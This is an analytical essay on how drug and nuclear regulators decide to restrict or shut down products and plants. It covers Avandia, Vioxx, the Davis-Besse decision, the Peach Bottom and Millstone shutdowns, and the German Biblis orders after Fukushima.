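The evidence that Avandia, a diabetes drug from GlaxoSmithKline, was dangerous looked weaker over time. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes*. The odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high for patients taking Avandia, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.98. The interval only just excluded 1, which would mean no effect. The estimate was based on 158 heart attacks, and most of the trials were designed to study something else.

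The FDA strengthened Avandia's warnings in 2007 but did not restrict the drug until September 2010, when it limited new prescriptions to patients whose blood sugar other drugs could not control. European regulators suspended Avandia entirely on the same day.

By then GlaxoSmithKline had finished RECORD, a trial with 4,447 patients. The risk of a heart attack on Avandia was 1.14 times the risk on other diabetes drugs, with a confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.63. But the doctors in RECORD knew which patients were taking Avandia, and an FDA reviewer found signs that they had handled some cases in a way that favoured the drug. The FDA therefore required an independent re-examination of the records, and researchers at Duke University reached much the same results as the original investigators. In November 2013 the FDA decided to remove the main restrictions, and in 2015 it ended the remaining special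 requirements.

The FDA took 40 months to restrict Avandia and another 38 to lift the restrictions. The delay, the restrictions or both were probably a mistake, but the evidence doesn't settle which. RECORD's confidence interval includes both 1 and 1.43, so the trial is consistent with a harmless drug and with the danger that Nissen and Wolski reported. Restricting the drug was still reasonable in 2010, because patients had other diabetes drugs and a mistaken restriction would have done them fairly little harm.

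### What slows a withdrawal down

Some harms are easy to trace to a product. Lactic acidosis is rare, so a cluster of cases among phenformin users stood out, and laboratories could identify the vaccine strain of chikungunya in Ixchiq patients. Heart attacks are harder to trace because they are common, especially among the older people who take arthritis drugs. If a drug raised the annual risk of a heart attack from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, a doctor with 100 patients taking it would see about three heart attacks in two years instead of two, and would have no reason to suspect the drug.

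Regulators rely heavily on doctors to report harmful reactions. Case reports were the best available evidence behind 71 percent of the withdrawals that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, although the share fell to 35 percent for drugs launched since 2000. But Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90 percent of serious reactions go unreported.

Medical records can reveal a risk that no individual doctor would notice. Moslemzadeh and colleagues looked at 3,218 British Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They first compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods. Using only the data available two years after launch, they found a risk nearly four times as high. When they instead compared these patients with similar people who had not fallen ill, they detected the risk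 in the data available after three years.

This evidence would have arrived in May 2001, two years after the British launch and almost a year after VIGOR. It could still have helped settle the argument about naproxen, more than three years before Merck withdrew the drug. But the fourfold figure may be inflated. When a new drug is becoming popular, patients are more likely to be taking it now than a few months ago, whether or not it harms them. The researchers also knew which drug and illness to look for, whereas a regulator scanning hundreds of drugs for dozens of illnesses would get many false alarms.

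Graham blamed part of the delay on the standard of proof. The FDA usually approves a drug only if trials show with 95 percent confidence that it works, which protects patients from useless drugs. According to Graham, reviewers also demanded 95 percent confidence that a drug already on sale was dangerous before they would act. Requiring that much proof of harm leaves patients exposed to dangerous drugs. Graham compared it to refusing to carry an umbrella unless the chance of rain is at least 95 percent.

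The complaint is sound, though the comparison is a little loose because statistical confidence is not the same as the probability that a drug is dangerous. By the formula for weighing the two errors, waiting for a 95 percent probability makes sense only if removing a safe drug would do 19 times as much harm as leaving a dangerous one on sale, which was hardly true of a painkiller with several substitutes.

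The people applying this standard had also approved the drug. In 2004, the FDA's Office of New Drugs both approved medicines and decided what to do if they later proved harmful. Graham's Office of Drug Safety could only try to persuade it. Graham testified that managers pressed him to soften his conclusions about high-dose Vioxx, and that one called his study "a scientific rumor" eight days before Merck withdrew the drug. He also cited the diabetes drug Rezulin, which left the British market in December 1997 because of liver failure but stayed on sale in the United States until March 2000.

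Graham was a party to the dispute, and others rejected parts of his account. HealthDay's *FDA, Drug Industry Under Fire on Safety* (2004) reported that FDA officials defended their record at the same hearing. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that Graham's superior disputed his warnings about several other drugs. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Merck's Heinley (2006) called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false". Still, the conflict of interest exists even if everyone acts in good faith. Reviewers who have concluded that a drug is safe will naturally look for other explanations when patients fall ill, and in this case naproxen provided one.

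Congress responded in 2007 by giving the FDA the power to order label changes and safety studies after approval, but it did not create a separate agency to decide on withdrawals. A reviewer with no stake in the approval would probably act sooner, though not always for better reasons. The biologics centre approved Ixchiq's new label under an acting director, then suspended the licence 16 days later under Prasad. Looking at the file afresh, he reached a different conclusion from nearly the same evidence, which makes it hard for a company to know what it would have to prove.

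## Reactor shutdown orders and the Davis-Besse decision

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a reactor to shut down at once and hold the hearing afterwards. In its first 28 years it ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, in 1987, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report examined a second order, which NRC staff drafted in November 2001 to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio but never issued. Less than four months later, the plant's owner found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor.

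### The power to order a shutdown

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC can modify, suspend or revoke a reactor's licence, following the procedure in 10 CFR 2.202. The five commissioners who head the agency have delegated the signing of these orders to the director of its reactor office. A shutdown therefore doesn't need a cabinet member's decision, whereas suspending a drug's approval does.

An owner can ordinarily contest an NRC order before it takes effect. However, the Administrative Procedure Act's exceptions for wilful misconduct and public safety let the NRC issue an immediately effective order, which stays in force during any challenge.

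The owner can then demand a hearing, which the NRC must hold quickly. The owner can also ask the presiding officer to lift the order's immediate effect, arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" instead of adequate evidence. Under the eCFR text, the owner must give specific reasons, backed by affidavits or other evidence. Under a 2015 NRC rule, the owner must start this challenge, but the NRC's staff must persuade the officer that the order needed to take effect immediately.

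The adequate evidence test is fairly modest, and its wording does not require proof that a reactor is dangerous. However, GAO found that the NRC had no guidance on how good the evidence must be to shut down a plant that may pose an undue risk.

### Adequate protection and cost

Adequate protection is the level of safety that the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure at any reactor, whatever the cost. The rule on cost comes from a dispute over backfits, which are new or changed requirements for plants that already have a licence. In 1985 the NRC issued a backfit rule that left room for considering cost when deciding what counted as adequate. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit struck it down in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). When the case returned to the court two years later, Judge Mikva recalled in *Union of Concerned Scientists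 v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* that considering cost at that stage had violated the Act.

The court did let the NRC consider cost when requiring more than adequate protection. The agency rewrote its rule in 1988, and the court upheld the new version. The NRC says it now does not consider cost when defining or ensuring adequate protection, or when making owners comply with existing requirements. Any other backfit must make the plant substantially safer, and the improvement must justify the expense.

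If a plant needs a new pump to be adequately safe, its owner must install the pump or stop operating. If the plant is already adequately safe and a second pump would make it safer still, the NRC has to weigh the benefit against the cost. Whether cost matters therefore depends on where adequate protection ends, and the NRC has never set a numerical limit. In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision*, NRC risk analyst Steven Long (2003) worked out what the limit seemed to be in practice. It had to be higher than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage (overheating that harms or melts the fuel) per year, because the NRC tolerated plants with estimated risks well above that.

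### The bulletin on cracked nozzles

Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor on Lake Erie, about 20 miles east of Toledo. A steel vessel holds the fuel and very hot water under high pressure. The vessel's lid, known as the head, weighs 80 tons and is about six inches thick, with a thin lining of stainless steel. Sixty-nine vertical tubes called nozzles pass through the head and guide the rods that control the nuclear reaction. The water contains boric acid, which also helps control the reaction but can corrode the head's carbon steel if it leaks.

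Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators found cracked nozzles at four American reactors. Most cracks ran along the nozzle, and workers would usually notice the resulting leak long before it became dangerous. But in two reactors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, some cracks ran around the nozzle. If a crack went all the way round, the pressure could blow the nozzle out of the head and let the cooling water escape. The fuel could then melt if the backup cooling failed too.

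In August 2001 the NRC sent a bulletin to the owners of the country's 69 pressurised water reactors. Twelve already had cracked nozzles or were highly susceptible to cracking. The NRC asked their owners to inspect the nozzles by 31 December, or to explain why the plants would still meet safety requirements until a later inspection. Owners had to answer a bulletin but did not have to do what it proposed.

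The inspections required a shutdown, and few teams had the necessary equipment. NRC staff set the deadline at the end of the year to give reactor owners time to arrange the inspections. One engineer later told the agency's inspector general, who was investigating the case, that the date had "no magical technical basis" (*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*, 2002).

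By November, the owners of ten of the twelve reactors had inspected them or agreed to do so by the deadline. The NRC gave an eleventh reactor, at the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan, 19 extra days because it had already been shut for about a month that autumn. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor on 30 March 2002. To justify the delay, it relied largely on its inspections of the head in 1996, 1998 and 2000. The photographs were so poor that NRC staff counted only the 1996 inspection.

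### The drafted order

According to Long, the staff saw two possible legal grounds for an order. FirstEnergy might be violating a requirement of its licence, or the plant might not provide adequate protection even if it met every requirement.

There was strong evidence for the first ground. The licence prohibited any leak through the reactor's pressure boundary, which includes the head and its nozzles, and the plant had to shut down within 36 hours if anyone found one. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule of thumb for small samples, gives a 7 in 8 chance that the seventh would leak as well. A FirstEnergy vice-president had also admitted a "high likelihood" of leaks, according to an internal NRC message quoted by NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group. But the staff decided they couldn't cite Davis-Besse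 for a leak that nobody had found.

They therefore drafted the order on the second ground. On 16 November the director of the reactor office sent it to the NRC's executive director. The draft described a "potentially hazardous condition" and required the plant to shut down by 31 December and inspect its nozzles. In a covering memorandum, the director wrote that the NRC could not assure adequate protection without the inspections and that running past the deadline was "unacceptable". The agency's lawyers had no legal objection. The executive director passed the draft to the commissioners on 21 November. The NRC's files contain another draft, headed "NRC orders Davis-Besse to shut down by December 31".

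### The compromise

On about 27 November, a senior NRC manager called FirstEnergy's president, told him the order was with the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. That afternoon, FirstEnergy offered to shut the plant by 16 February, which it said was the earliest it could have new fuel. Until then, it would lower the reactor's temperature from 605°F to 598°F to slow the cracking, and cut back maintenance on the backup safety systems so that they stayed available. It would also dedicate an operator to starting emergency cooling if a nozzle blew out.

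These measures were weak. One NRC official called them "window dressing" because lowering the temperature by seven degrees for seven weeks would hardly affect the cracks. The staff thought the dedicated operator would help the most, but later learned that this person would have other duties.

Between 12 and 16 officials met on 28 November to discuss the offer and voted twice. In the first vote, three wanted to issue the order. The second vote was only about whether a nozzle was likely to blow out before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it was not. The inspector general treated the second vote as agreement that there was no significant safety concern. Long, one of the three, reasonably objected that he had not agreed to that, since an accident can be unlikely and still be too probable to accept.

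None of the three felt strongly enough to file a formal dissent at the time. The director dropped the order on 29 November. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a report by critics of the NRC, complained that the staff had deliberated much longer over the order than over dropping it.

### The staff's risk numbers

The staff multiplied their own estimate of how often a nozzle would blow out by FirstEnergy's estimate of how often such an accident would damage the core. GAO reconstructed the calculation:

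| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Chance that a nozzle blows out, per year | 1 in 50 |
| Chance that this accident damages the core | 1 in 370 |
| Added risk of core damage, per year | 1 in 18,500 |
| Added risk of core damage during the seven-week delay | 1 in 200,000 |

The last figure is based on a delay of a tenth of a year. The actual delay was 47 days, so 1 in 144,000 would be more accurate. The staff put the chance of a nozzle blowing out during the delay, with or without core damage, at about 1 in 500.

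These risks were small but well above the NRC's own guidelines. The agency would normally refuse a licence change that added more than 1 in 100,000 a year to the risk of core damage. The cracks added more than five times that, which roughly doubled Davis-Besse's estimated risk. For temporary relaxations of safety requirements, another guideline suggested a limit of 1 in 2 million over the whole period, and the risk from the delay was ten times that.

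NRC officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it was temporary, and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants. They also argued that they could average the seven weeks' risk over a full year, counting the rest of the year as free of risk, which would bring it below the limit. GAO's consultants compared this to saying that someone who drives at 100 miles per hour a tenth of the time, and keeps the car in a garage otherwise, drives at only 10 miles per hour. GAO found no sign that anyone at the NRC had done this averaging before February 2004.

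Long pointed out that the risk had begun before 1 January. Davis-Besse would already have run for about 150 days between the bulletin and the deadline. At the staff's estimated rate, that adds about 1 in 45,000 to the risk of core damage, which is over the limit even after averaging. The method the NRC used to justify a delay beyond 31 December would therefore not have justified waiting even until then.

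He also objected to judging the nozzles by core damage alone, because NRC regulations require an "extremely low probability" of leaks and ruptures in the pressure boundary itself. If two of the country's 69 pressurised water reactors blew out a nozzle every year, hardly anyone would call such accidents extremely improbable. Yet the average risk of core damage would rise by 2/69 × 1/370, or about 1 in 12,800 a year, which is less than the 1 in 10,000 that the NRC seemed to tolerate.

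The estimate was also shaky. In a briefing on 30 November, which NIRS quotes, the staff put the added risk between about 1 in 900,000 and 1 in 7,700 a year. FirstEnergy's assessment covered only 65 of the 69 nozzles because the company assumed that the central ones could not blow out. The staff's calculation left out the possibility that leaking acid would corrode the head.

If the estimate had been right, the delay would have been easy to defend on economic grounds. If a separate shutdown for the inspection would have cost $10 million, avoiding a 1 in 200,000 chance of core damage would have justified the expense only if the accident would do at least $2 trillion in harm. The case for the order therefore depended on distrusting the estimate, or on holding that the plant fell below the standard of adequate protection, under which regulators do not consider cost.

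### The cavity

FirstEnergy shut the reactor on 16 February 2002 and found 24 cracks in five nozzles. Nine went through the wall, but only one ran around a nozzle, and it was shallow. The staff had predicted the cracking well.

In March, during the repairs, workers discovered a cavity in the head beside one of the nozzles. Boric acid had dissolved the full thickness of the head's steel over an area about five inches long and four to five inches wide. Only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, was holding back the water. The lining was not designed to contain the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking.

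In May 2004 the NRC released a preliminary estimate that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months after 16 February 2002 before the head failed. The agency warned that it knew little about how fast the corrosion and cracks would have grown. Even FirstEnergy's preferred date, 30 March, was about two weeks before the earliest estimated failure. The seven-week delay used up some of the remaining margin but probably did not bring the plant to the brink of an accident.

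The inspection mattered more than its exact date. The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, and FirstEnergy had restarted the plant after refuelling in 2000 without removing all the acid deposits from the head. If it had done the same in spring 2002, the head could well have failed during the next period of operation.

There had been other signs of a leak. Workers had seldom needed to clean the air coolers in the containment building, but between late 1998 and May 2001 they cleared boric acid from them 28 times. Acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and their filters also collected rust. The NRC's resident inspectors knew about these problems but did not recognise what they might mean. The agency had concluded in a 1994 internal memorandum that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head, but it expected serious damage to take at least six to nine years.

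### The investigations and the staff's defence

The inspector general reported in December 2002 that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also found that the NRC seemed to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance of safety should have been enough. The staff had not fully understood FirstEnergy's measures and did not give the company written reasons for the decision until a year later.

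In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, NRC chairman Richard Meserve (2003) replied for all the commissioners. They accepted the criticism of the paperwork but rejected nearly everything else. They said that the bulletin had always allowed owners to justify a later date, that the staff had prepared an order only in case it was needed, and that the staff's judgement of the cracks had proved correct. Nobody at the NRC had known about the cavity, they argued, so using it to condemn a decision about cracks was "Monday-morning quarterbacking". Meserve also insisted that the staff had considered cost only after satisfying themselves that the plant was safe.

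The complaint about hindsight is largely fair. NRC staff also depended on what FirstEnergy told them. GAO accepted that some of this information was inconsistent with what investigators later found, and that more complete information might have revealed the damage in autumn 2001. But it added that NRC officials already knew some of the missing facts and could have asked for others.

Meserve's account of cost is harder to check. The NRC could lawfully consider cost if the plant had adequate protection until 16 February, but the staff kept no record of the meeting where they supposedly established this. Twelve days before that meeting, the director had written that the NRC could not assure adequate protection past 31 December. Two days after it, staff told the commissioners' assistants that the delay did not explicitly meet four of the NRC's five principles for decisions about risk.

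The director told the inspector general that he had never intended to issue the order, because he lacked a regulatory basis for it. Meserve answered that no senior official remembered the director raising such doubts, and that the NRC would certainly have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. Whichever account is right, the draft was useful as a threat. FirstEnergy had insisted on 30 March for almost three months, but agreed to shut down six weeks earlier within hours of learning about the order.

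GAO judged the outcome more cautiously than the inspector general did. It did not necessarily fault the decision, given what the NRC knew and that no accident followed, but it concluded that the process lacked credibility. The NRC had no guidance on shutdowns, so staff had used the guidance for licence changes, and they had not followed it consistently. GAO recommended guidance on which factors to consider, how much weight to give them and how to judge the evidence. The NRC (2004) replied that GAO's draft was not balanced. It considered its existing guidance sufficient in the vast majority of cases and preferred to leave the unusual ones to senior managers.

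### Proof that only a shutdown could supply

GAO called the NRC's position a Catch-22 because the NRC wanted proof of a leak before it would order a shutdown, but inspectors could get that proof only if the reactor was shut down. Davis-Besse would have had to close within 36 hours of a confirmed leak, but the NRC let it run for months when the chance of a leak was roughly 7 in 8.

Meserve denied that the NRC had demanded absolute proof. The staff needed to establish a leak only to cite FirstEnergy for breaking its licence, and they had based the draft order on adequate protection instead. He was right about the draft, but the staff still needed inspection data, because they could not show that protection was inadequate without a reliable estimate of the risk. Long had warned during the discussions that they were using unreliable models to make the inspection seem less urgent.

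He proposed treating an order to inspect differently from a finding that an owner has broken the rules. Such an order is meant to obtain information, so it makes no sense to require that information before issuing one. The NRC should still consider the burden on the owner, but it can use its judgement and draw on evidence from similar plants. Leaks at six out of six similar reactors were surely more than "mere suspicion". The regulation probably left the NRC free to act, and the agency's staff held themselves to a stricter standard.

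Officials will tend to undervalue an inspection if they consider only the hazard they already suspect. At Davis-Besse they worried about nozzles blowing out, and the inspection showed that this was unlikely. It also led to the discovery of a much more dangerous problem that their calculations had not included. Because no estimate can include a hazard nobody has thought of, officials have reason to order an inspection on weaker evidence than they would need for a long shutdown.

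The staff also had trouble defending the deadline. They had no good answer when the commissioners' assistants asked why a reactor that was safe to run on 31 December would be unsafe on 5 January. Any deadline would have raised the same question, because the risk builds up gradually. The staff could have replied that each extra week added risk and that owners had already had five months to arrange an inspection.

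The NRC's routine inspection rules let owners leave the insulation on the reactor vessel head, where it could hide some of the nozzles. French regulators required owners to remove the insulation and examine the nozzles every time they refuelled, and more often once they found signs of cracking. Nobody had to show that a particular reactor was leaking before its nozzles were examined. Many French plants replaced their heads because that was cheaper than repeated inspections.

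## Reactors shut for poor management or an accident elsewhere

At Davis-Besse, the NRC suspected cracks in the reactor. It has also halted reactors without finding anything wrong with their equipment, because it distrusted the people running them or because of an accident at another plant. It issued the 1987 order, which GAO counted as its only shutdown of an operating plant, because operators had slept on duty.

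### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

On 24 March 1987 the NRC's regional office received a tip that control room operators at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors, were sleeping on duty. Seven days later the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Unit 3 had to shut down within 36 hours, and Unit 2 was already down for refuelling.

The agency checked the tip before ordering the shutdown but did not wait for a full inquiry. Victor Stello, the NRC executive director who had written the order, reported in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988) that the first phase of an investigation had confirmed the tip. Operators had sometimes slept and sometimes left the control room area unattended. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), this had gone on for at least five months, mostly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., and shift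 supervisors had slept too. Managers up to and above the shift superintendent either knew and condoned it or should have known.

None of this showed that the reactors were defective. The NRC argued that operators have to notice trouble and respond in time, which they cannot do while asleep. Its argument about the managers was more important, because a company with a few sleepy operators could discipline them and keep its reactors running. Stello reasoned that the company knew or should have known that its staff were unwilling or unable to follow the rules, and had failed to correct them. *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (Lochbaum, 2018) quotes his conclusion that the NRC "lacks reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, and that continued operation was therefore "an immediate threat to the public health and safety".

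Stello did not estimate the chance of an accident. The NRC has to ensure adequate protection at every reactor, and he treated the loss of assurance that the plant was safe as sufficient grounds for a halt, even without knowing that it was dangerous. The inspector general later faulted the NRC for demanding more than a loss of assurance at Davis-Besse.

The company's record gave Stello some support. The NRC had fined it $200,000 in June 1986 after operators withdrew a control rod out of sequence, and had penalised it again in February 1987 over the dismissal of an employee engaged in legally protected activities. *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*, a GAO report, found that Peach Bottom's performance ratings were lower than those of 15 other plants. However, only five of those plants had fewer inspection violations, so a count of violations would not have singled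 out Peach Bottom.

The NRC's routine assessments had not revealed the problem either. In June 1986, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, the agency found in its annual report that "well qualified individuals with a positive attitude" operated the plant. This may have been true then, since investigators traced the sleeping back only five months. But the practice was widespread by the time the NRC heard of it. The agency later cited all 36 licensed operators at the plant and fined 33 of them between $500 and $1,000 each. These were its first fines on individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*.

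The NRC reacted differently about 20 years later, when it heard that security guards at Peach Bottom were sleeping and that managers knew. A month later it wrote to the owner to ask about the guards. The owner replied that they were attentive, and NRC inspectors who checked on 22 August 2007 agreed. In September a New York television station broadcast videos that showed guards asleep on three dates that summer, one of them 12 days before the inspectors' check. The NRC issued a formal finding against the owner but did not fine it or order a shutdown.

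Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which presses for stricter nuclear safety, argues that the NRC must have been too harsh in 1987 or too lenient in 2007. There is a reasonable distinction between the cases. Guards are one of several layers of security, and the NRC judged that the plan as a whole still protected the public, whereas nobody else can take over from a sleeping control room crew. But Stello had relied heavily on what managers tolerated, and the two cases look much the same on that point. The NRC also investigated for itself in 1987, while in 2007 it began by asking the company, which it had reason to distrust.

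### Fear of reporting at Millstone

Northeast Utilities shut Unit 1 of its Millstone plant in Connecticut for planned refuelling in November 1995, while the NRC was already investigating how the company ran it. By the following June all three units were down, and the NRC put them in Category 3 of its watch list, which was for plants with weaknesses serious enough to keep them shut until the owner had shown substantial improvement. The NRC did not need to order a running reactor to stop, but the units could restart only with the commissioners' authorisation (NRC, 1998).

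The NRC found that Millstone had departed from the documents on which each reactor's licence rests, which describe how engineers designed the plant and how staff will run it. It also found that the company had repeatedly failed to correct problems. The company agreed to hire independent engineers to check its corrections to the design and management of all three units, and on 14 August 1996 the NRC made that agreement binding through a confirmatory order that took effect immediately (NRC, 1996).

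In October an NRC review team concluded that the work environment and management failures were the main reasons for Millstone's continuing trouble handling employees' safety concerns. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) required an outside body to monitor how the company handled those concerns. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), the owner, a contractor and NRC inspectors each investigated and found that safety problems had built up because workers feared that managers would punish them for reporting any.

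When workers are afraid to report faults, nearly all the other evidence about a plant becomes less reliable. A short list of known faults is mildly reassuring if workers report freely, but frightened workers may leave faults off it, and the regulator cannot tell from the records whether they have. Inspecting one pump or pipe at Millstone would not have resolved this doubt. The doubt applied to all three reactors because they shared the same management, despite their different designs, which makes the shutdown a clear example of a halt aimed at a company.

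A weakness of the argument is that "poor safety culture" is vague enough to fit almost any company a regulator dislikes. At Millstone, the NRC also found breaches of its rules and substantiated cases of retaliation, and it fined the owner for them. Without such specific findings, an owner could fairly complain that it had no way to show it had improved.

### A mistake in a computer code

GAO's count of shutdown orders omits March 1979, when the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down because their engineers had used faulty software. At least one, Surry 1 in Virginia, was running at the time. The others were Surry 2, Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York and Maine Yankee.

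The software calculated how much stress an earthquake would put on a plant's pipes. The ground shakes horizontally and vertically, and either motion can push a pipe in both directions. Engineers calculate the loads from each motion separately and then combine them. Stone and Webster, the engineering firm involved in all five plants, had an older code that added the loads with their plus and minus signs, so opposite pushes cancelled. This is valid only if engineers know the timing of the loads, because pushes that peak at different moments don't cancel.

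If the horizontal motion produces a load of +5 and the vertical motion a load of −4, the old code would give a combined load of 1. Newer codes take the square root of the sum of the squares, √(25 + 16), which is about 6.4. In *without regard to economic and social*, a critical account of the shutdown, Devanney reports that the mistake made the calculated loads between a third and a sixth of what they should have been.

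The NRC took months to learn about the error. In 1978 Stone and Webster was rechecking pipes at Beaver Valley, and its newer code predicted much higher stresses than the old one. On 26 October the plant's owner told the NRC about a related error in hand calculations. A chronology that the NRC (1979) sent to Congress lists two visits by inspectors over the next three weeks and four telephone calls around the start of December, none of which cleared up the matter. On 6 December the owner reported that it had "satisfactorily completed" the correction, and mentioned the disagreement between the codes without explaining it. The NRC received the explanation at a meeting on 8 March 1979.

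The NRC then took only five days to act. By 9 March it knew which other reactors were affected, and the owner of Beaver Valley stopped running its plant. NRC staff spent the weekend at Stone and Webster's offices in Boston, reviewing recalculated results. Several of Beaver Valley's piping systems would exceed the permitted stress in the largest earthquake the plant was supposed to withstand. A few would exceed it even in a smaller earthquake that might well strike during the plant's life. On 13 March the NRC ordered all five reactors to go into cold shutdown within 48 hours, or to stay there if they were already in it.

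Stone and Webster had confirmed that it used the same version of the same code at Surry, and said to expect a similar problem there. The NRC cited no recalculation of Surry's own pipes. It concluded only that an earthquake "could" have serious effects, and in a notice it called this a "prudent" assumption until someone had redone the calculations.

The conclusion was still well founded, because everyone could see how the error worked and that the same code would repeat it. The error was also unusually dangerous. Reactors have several safety systems so that one can take over if another fails, but Stone and Webster had used the same faulty code to design pipes in many of these systems. The NRC (1979) explained that a single earthquake might break a pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor and also disable the emergency systems meant to replace that water.

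If an earthquake strong enough to break the pipes struck such a site once a century, which is probably too high a rate, the chance of one during the 72 days that Maine Yankee's order lasted would be about 1 in 500. That is roughly the NRC's later estimate of the chance that a nozzle would blow out at Davis-Besse during the delay. But the staff expected emergency cooling to save the fuel in nearly every such accident at Davis-Besse. They could not count on it in 1979, so a similar chance of an accident starting meant a far greater chance of a meltdown.

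Witnesses for Stone and Webster told Congress that it would have been enough to run the plants at lower power, keep an earthquake watch or bring in more staff. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, answered each proposal in a letter to Congressman John Dingell. He said lower power would not reduce the stress on the pipes, because their temperature and pressure would stay the same. Nobody could forecast earthquakes well enough for a watch to be useful. Extra staff might help after an earthquake but would not make the pipes stronger. These are good answers, but they depend on knowing exactly what the fault was. Regulators who ground an aircraft without knowing the cause cannot rule out milder measures so confidently.

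Hendrie also wrote in his letter that about two dozen operating plants had used some form of the same addition, half of them extensively. The NRC asked the owners of those plants to plan a re-evaluation and, where necessary, to upgrade their equipment. Hendrie did not explain why the five reactors had to shut down before recalculating when these plants could recalculate first. The NRC had seen alarming results from Beaver Valley and may have had none from these plants, but it had seen none from Surry either.

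### Babcock and Wilcox reactors after Three Mile Island

Fifteen days after these orders, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Babcock and Wilcox had designed that reactor and those at several other plants.

In a pressurised water reactor, heat from the reactor boils a separate supply of water in steam generators, and the steam drives the turbines. Babcock and Wilcox's steam generators held relatively little of this water, so if the supply faltered, they could soon lose much of their ability to cool the reactor. In its order for Rancho Seco, a plant in California, the NRC described reactors of this design as "unusually sensitive" to such disturbances.

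The NRC had stronger evidence here than at Surry, where no pipe had broken, because there had been an actual accident and a design feature helped to explain it. But it proceeded more gently. The staff negotiated with the reactors' owners, and on 7 May the commissioners voted 5–0 for orders that confirmed what the owners of Rancho Seco and of the three reactors at Oconee, in South Carolina, had agreed to do.

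Two of the Oconee reactors could keep running for the time being. The Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned for their immediate shutdown, pointing out that all the other Babcock and Wilcox reactors had stopped. It believed the commissioners had let these two run because they feared a power shortage, and it submitted an analysis showing that the region had plenty of spare capacity.

The commissioners refused. Chilk (1979), the NRC's secretary, replied that public safety did not require all three Oconee reactors to stop at once, and that the commissioners had reached this judgement "without regard for questions of power availability". But he added that one commissioner, Peter Bradford, thought power supply was relevant to the timing.

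Chilk's answer does not settle whether the design was too dangerous to run without changes, in which case Oconee should have stopped too, or safe enough to run for a few more weeks, in which case the other owners had stopped sooner than they needed to. The NRC did not have to choose, because it had the owners' agreement and none of them was asking it to justify treating Oconee differently. The petition for a wider halt came from outside the industry, and the NRC could dismiss it in a one-page letter.

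### Two responses to Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. The NRC let American reactors keep running while a task force spent 90 days reviewing what the accident meant for them. In July the task force concluded that continued operation posed no imminent risk and recommended changes to the rules. In March 2012 the NRC ordered owners to prepare for a long loss of power, among other things.

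Germany acted within a week. On 14 March the federal government announced a moratorium on its recent decision to let reactors run for longer, and state environment ministries then ordered eight older reactors, out of 17 in the country, to shut for three months. Only five of the eight were running at the time. According to the Bundestag (2011), Germany's parliament, Brunsbüttel and Krümmel had been out of service since 2007, and Biblis B had been down for maintenance since February.

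The government relied on section 19(3) of the Atomic Act, which lets regulators order a temporary stop. According to the Öko-Institut (2011), a German environmental research institute, the government argued that the section required only a suspicion of danger, not a concrete danger, and that under nuclear law a well-founded uncertainty about possible harm could count as suspicion. EASA grounded the 737 MAX on similar reasoning, but it was comparing two crashes of the same model, whereas the German reactors had neither Fukushima's design nor its exposure to tsunamis.

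### Why the Biblis orders were unlawful

The energy company RWE owned both reactors at Biblis, in the state of Hesse. On 18 March Hesse's environment ministry ordered RWE to shut down Biblis A immediately and barred it from restarting Biblis B for three months. RWE sued on 1 April. It was the only owner to challenge the shutdowns in court, according to Power Magazine's *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules*.

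Hesse's highest administrative court, in Kassel, ruled for RWE on 27 February 2013. The Hessischer Landtag's *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), the report of a state parliamentary inquiry, summarises the judgment. The court gave two independent reasons:

- **Procedure.** The ministry had not properly heard RWE before issuing the orders.
- **Substance.** The conditions for using section 19(3) were not met, the ministry had not exercised its discretion properly, and a three-month shutdown was disproportionate.

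Hesse tried to appeal, but the Federal Administrative Court, Germany's top administrative court, rejected the attempt on 20 December 2013. It held that the lack of a hearing was enough by itself to support the result, so it did not consider the substance, including whether an accident abroad can justify stopping a reactor at home.

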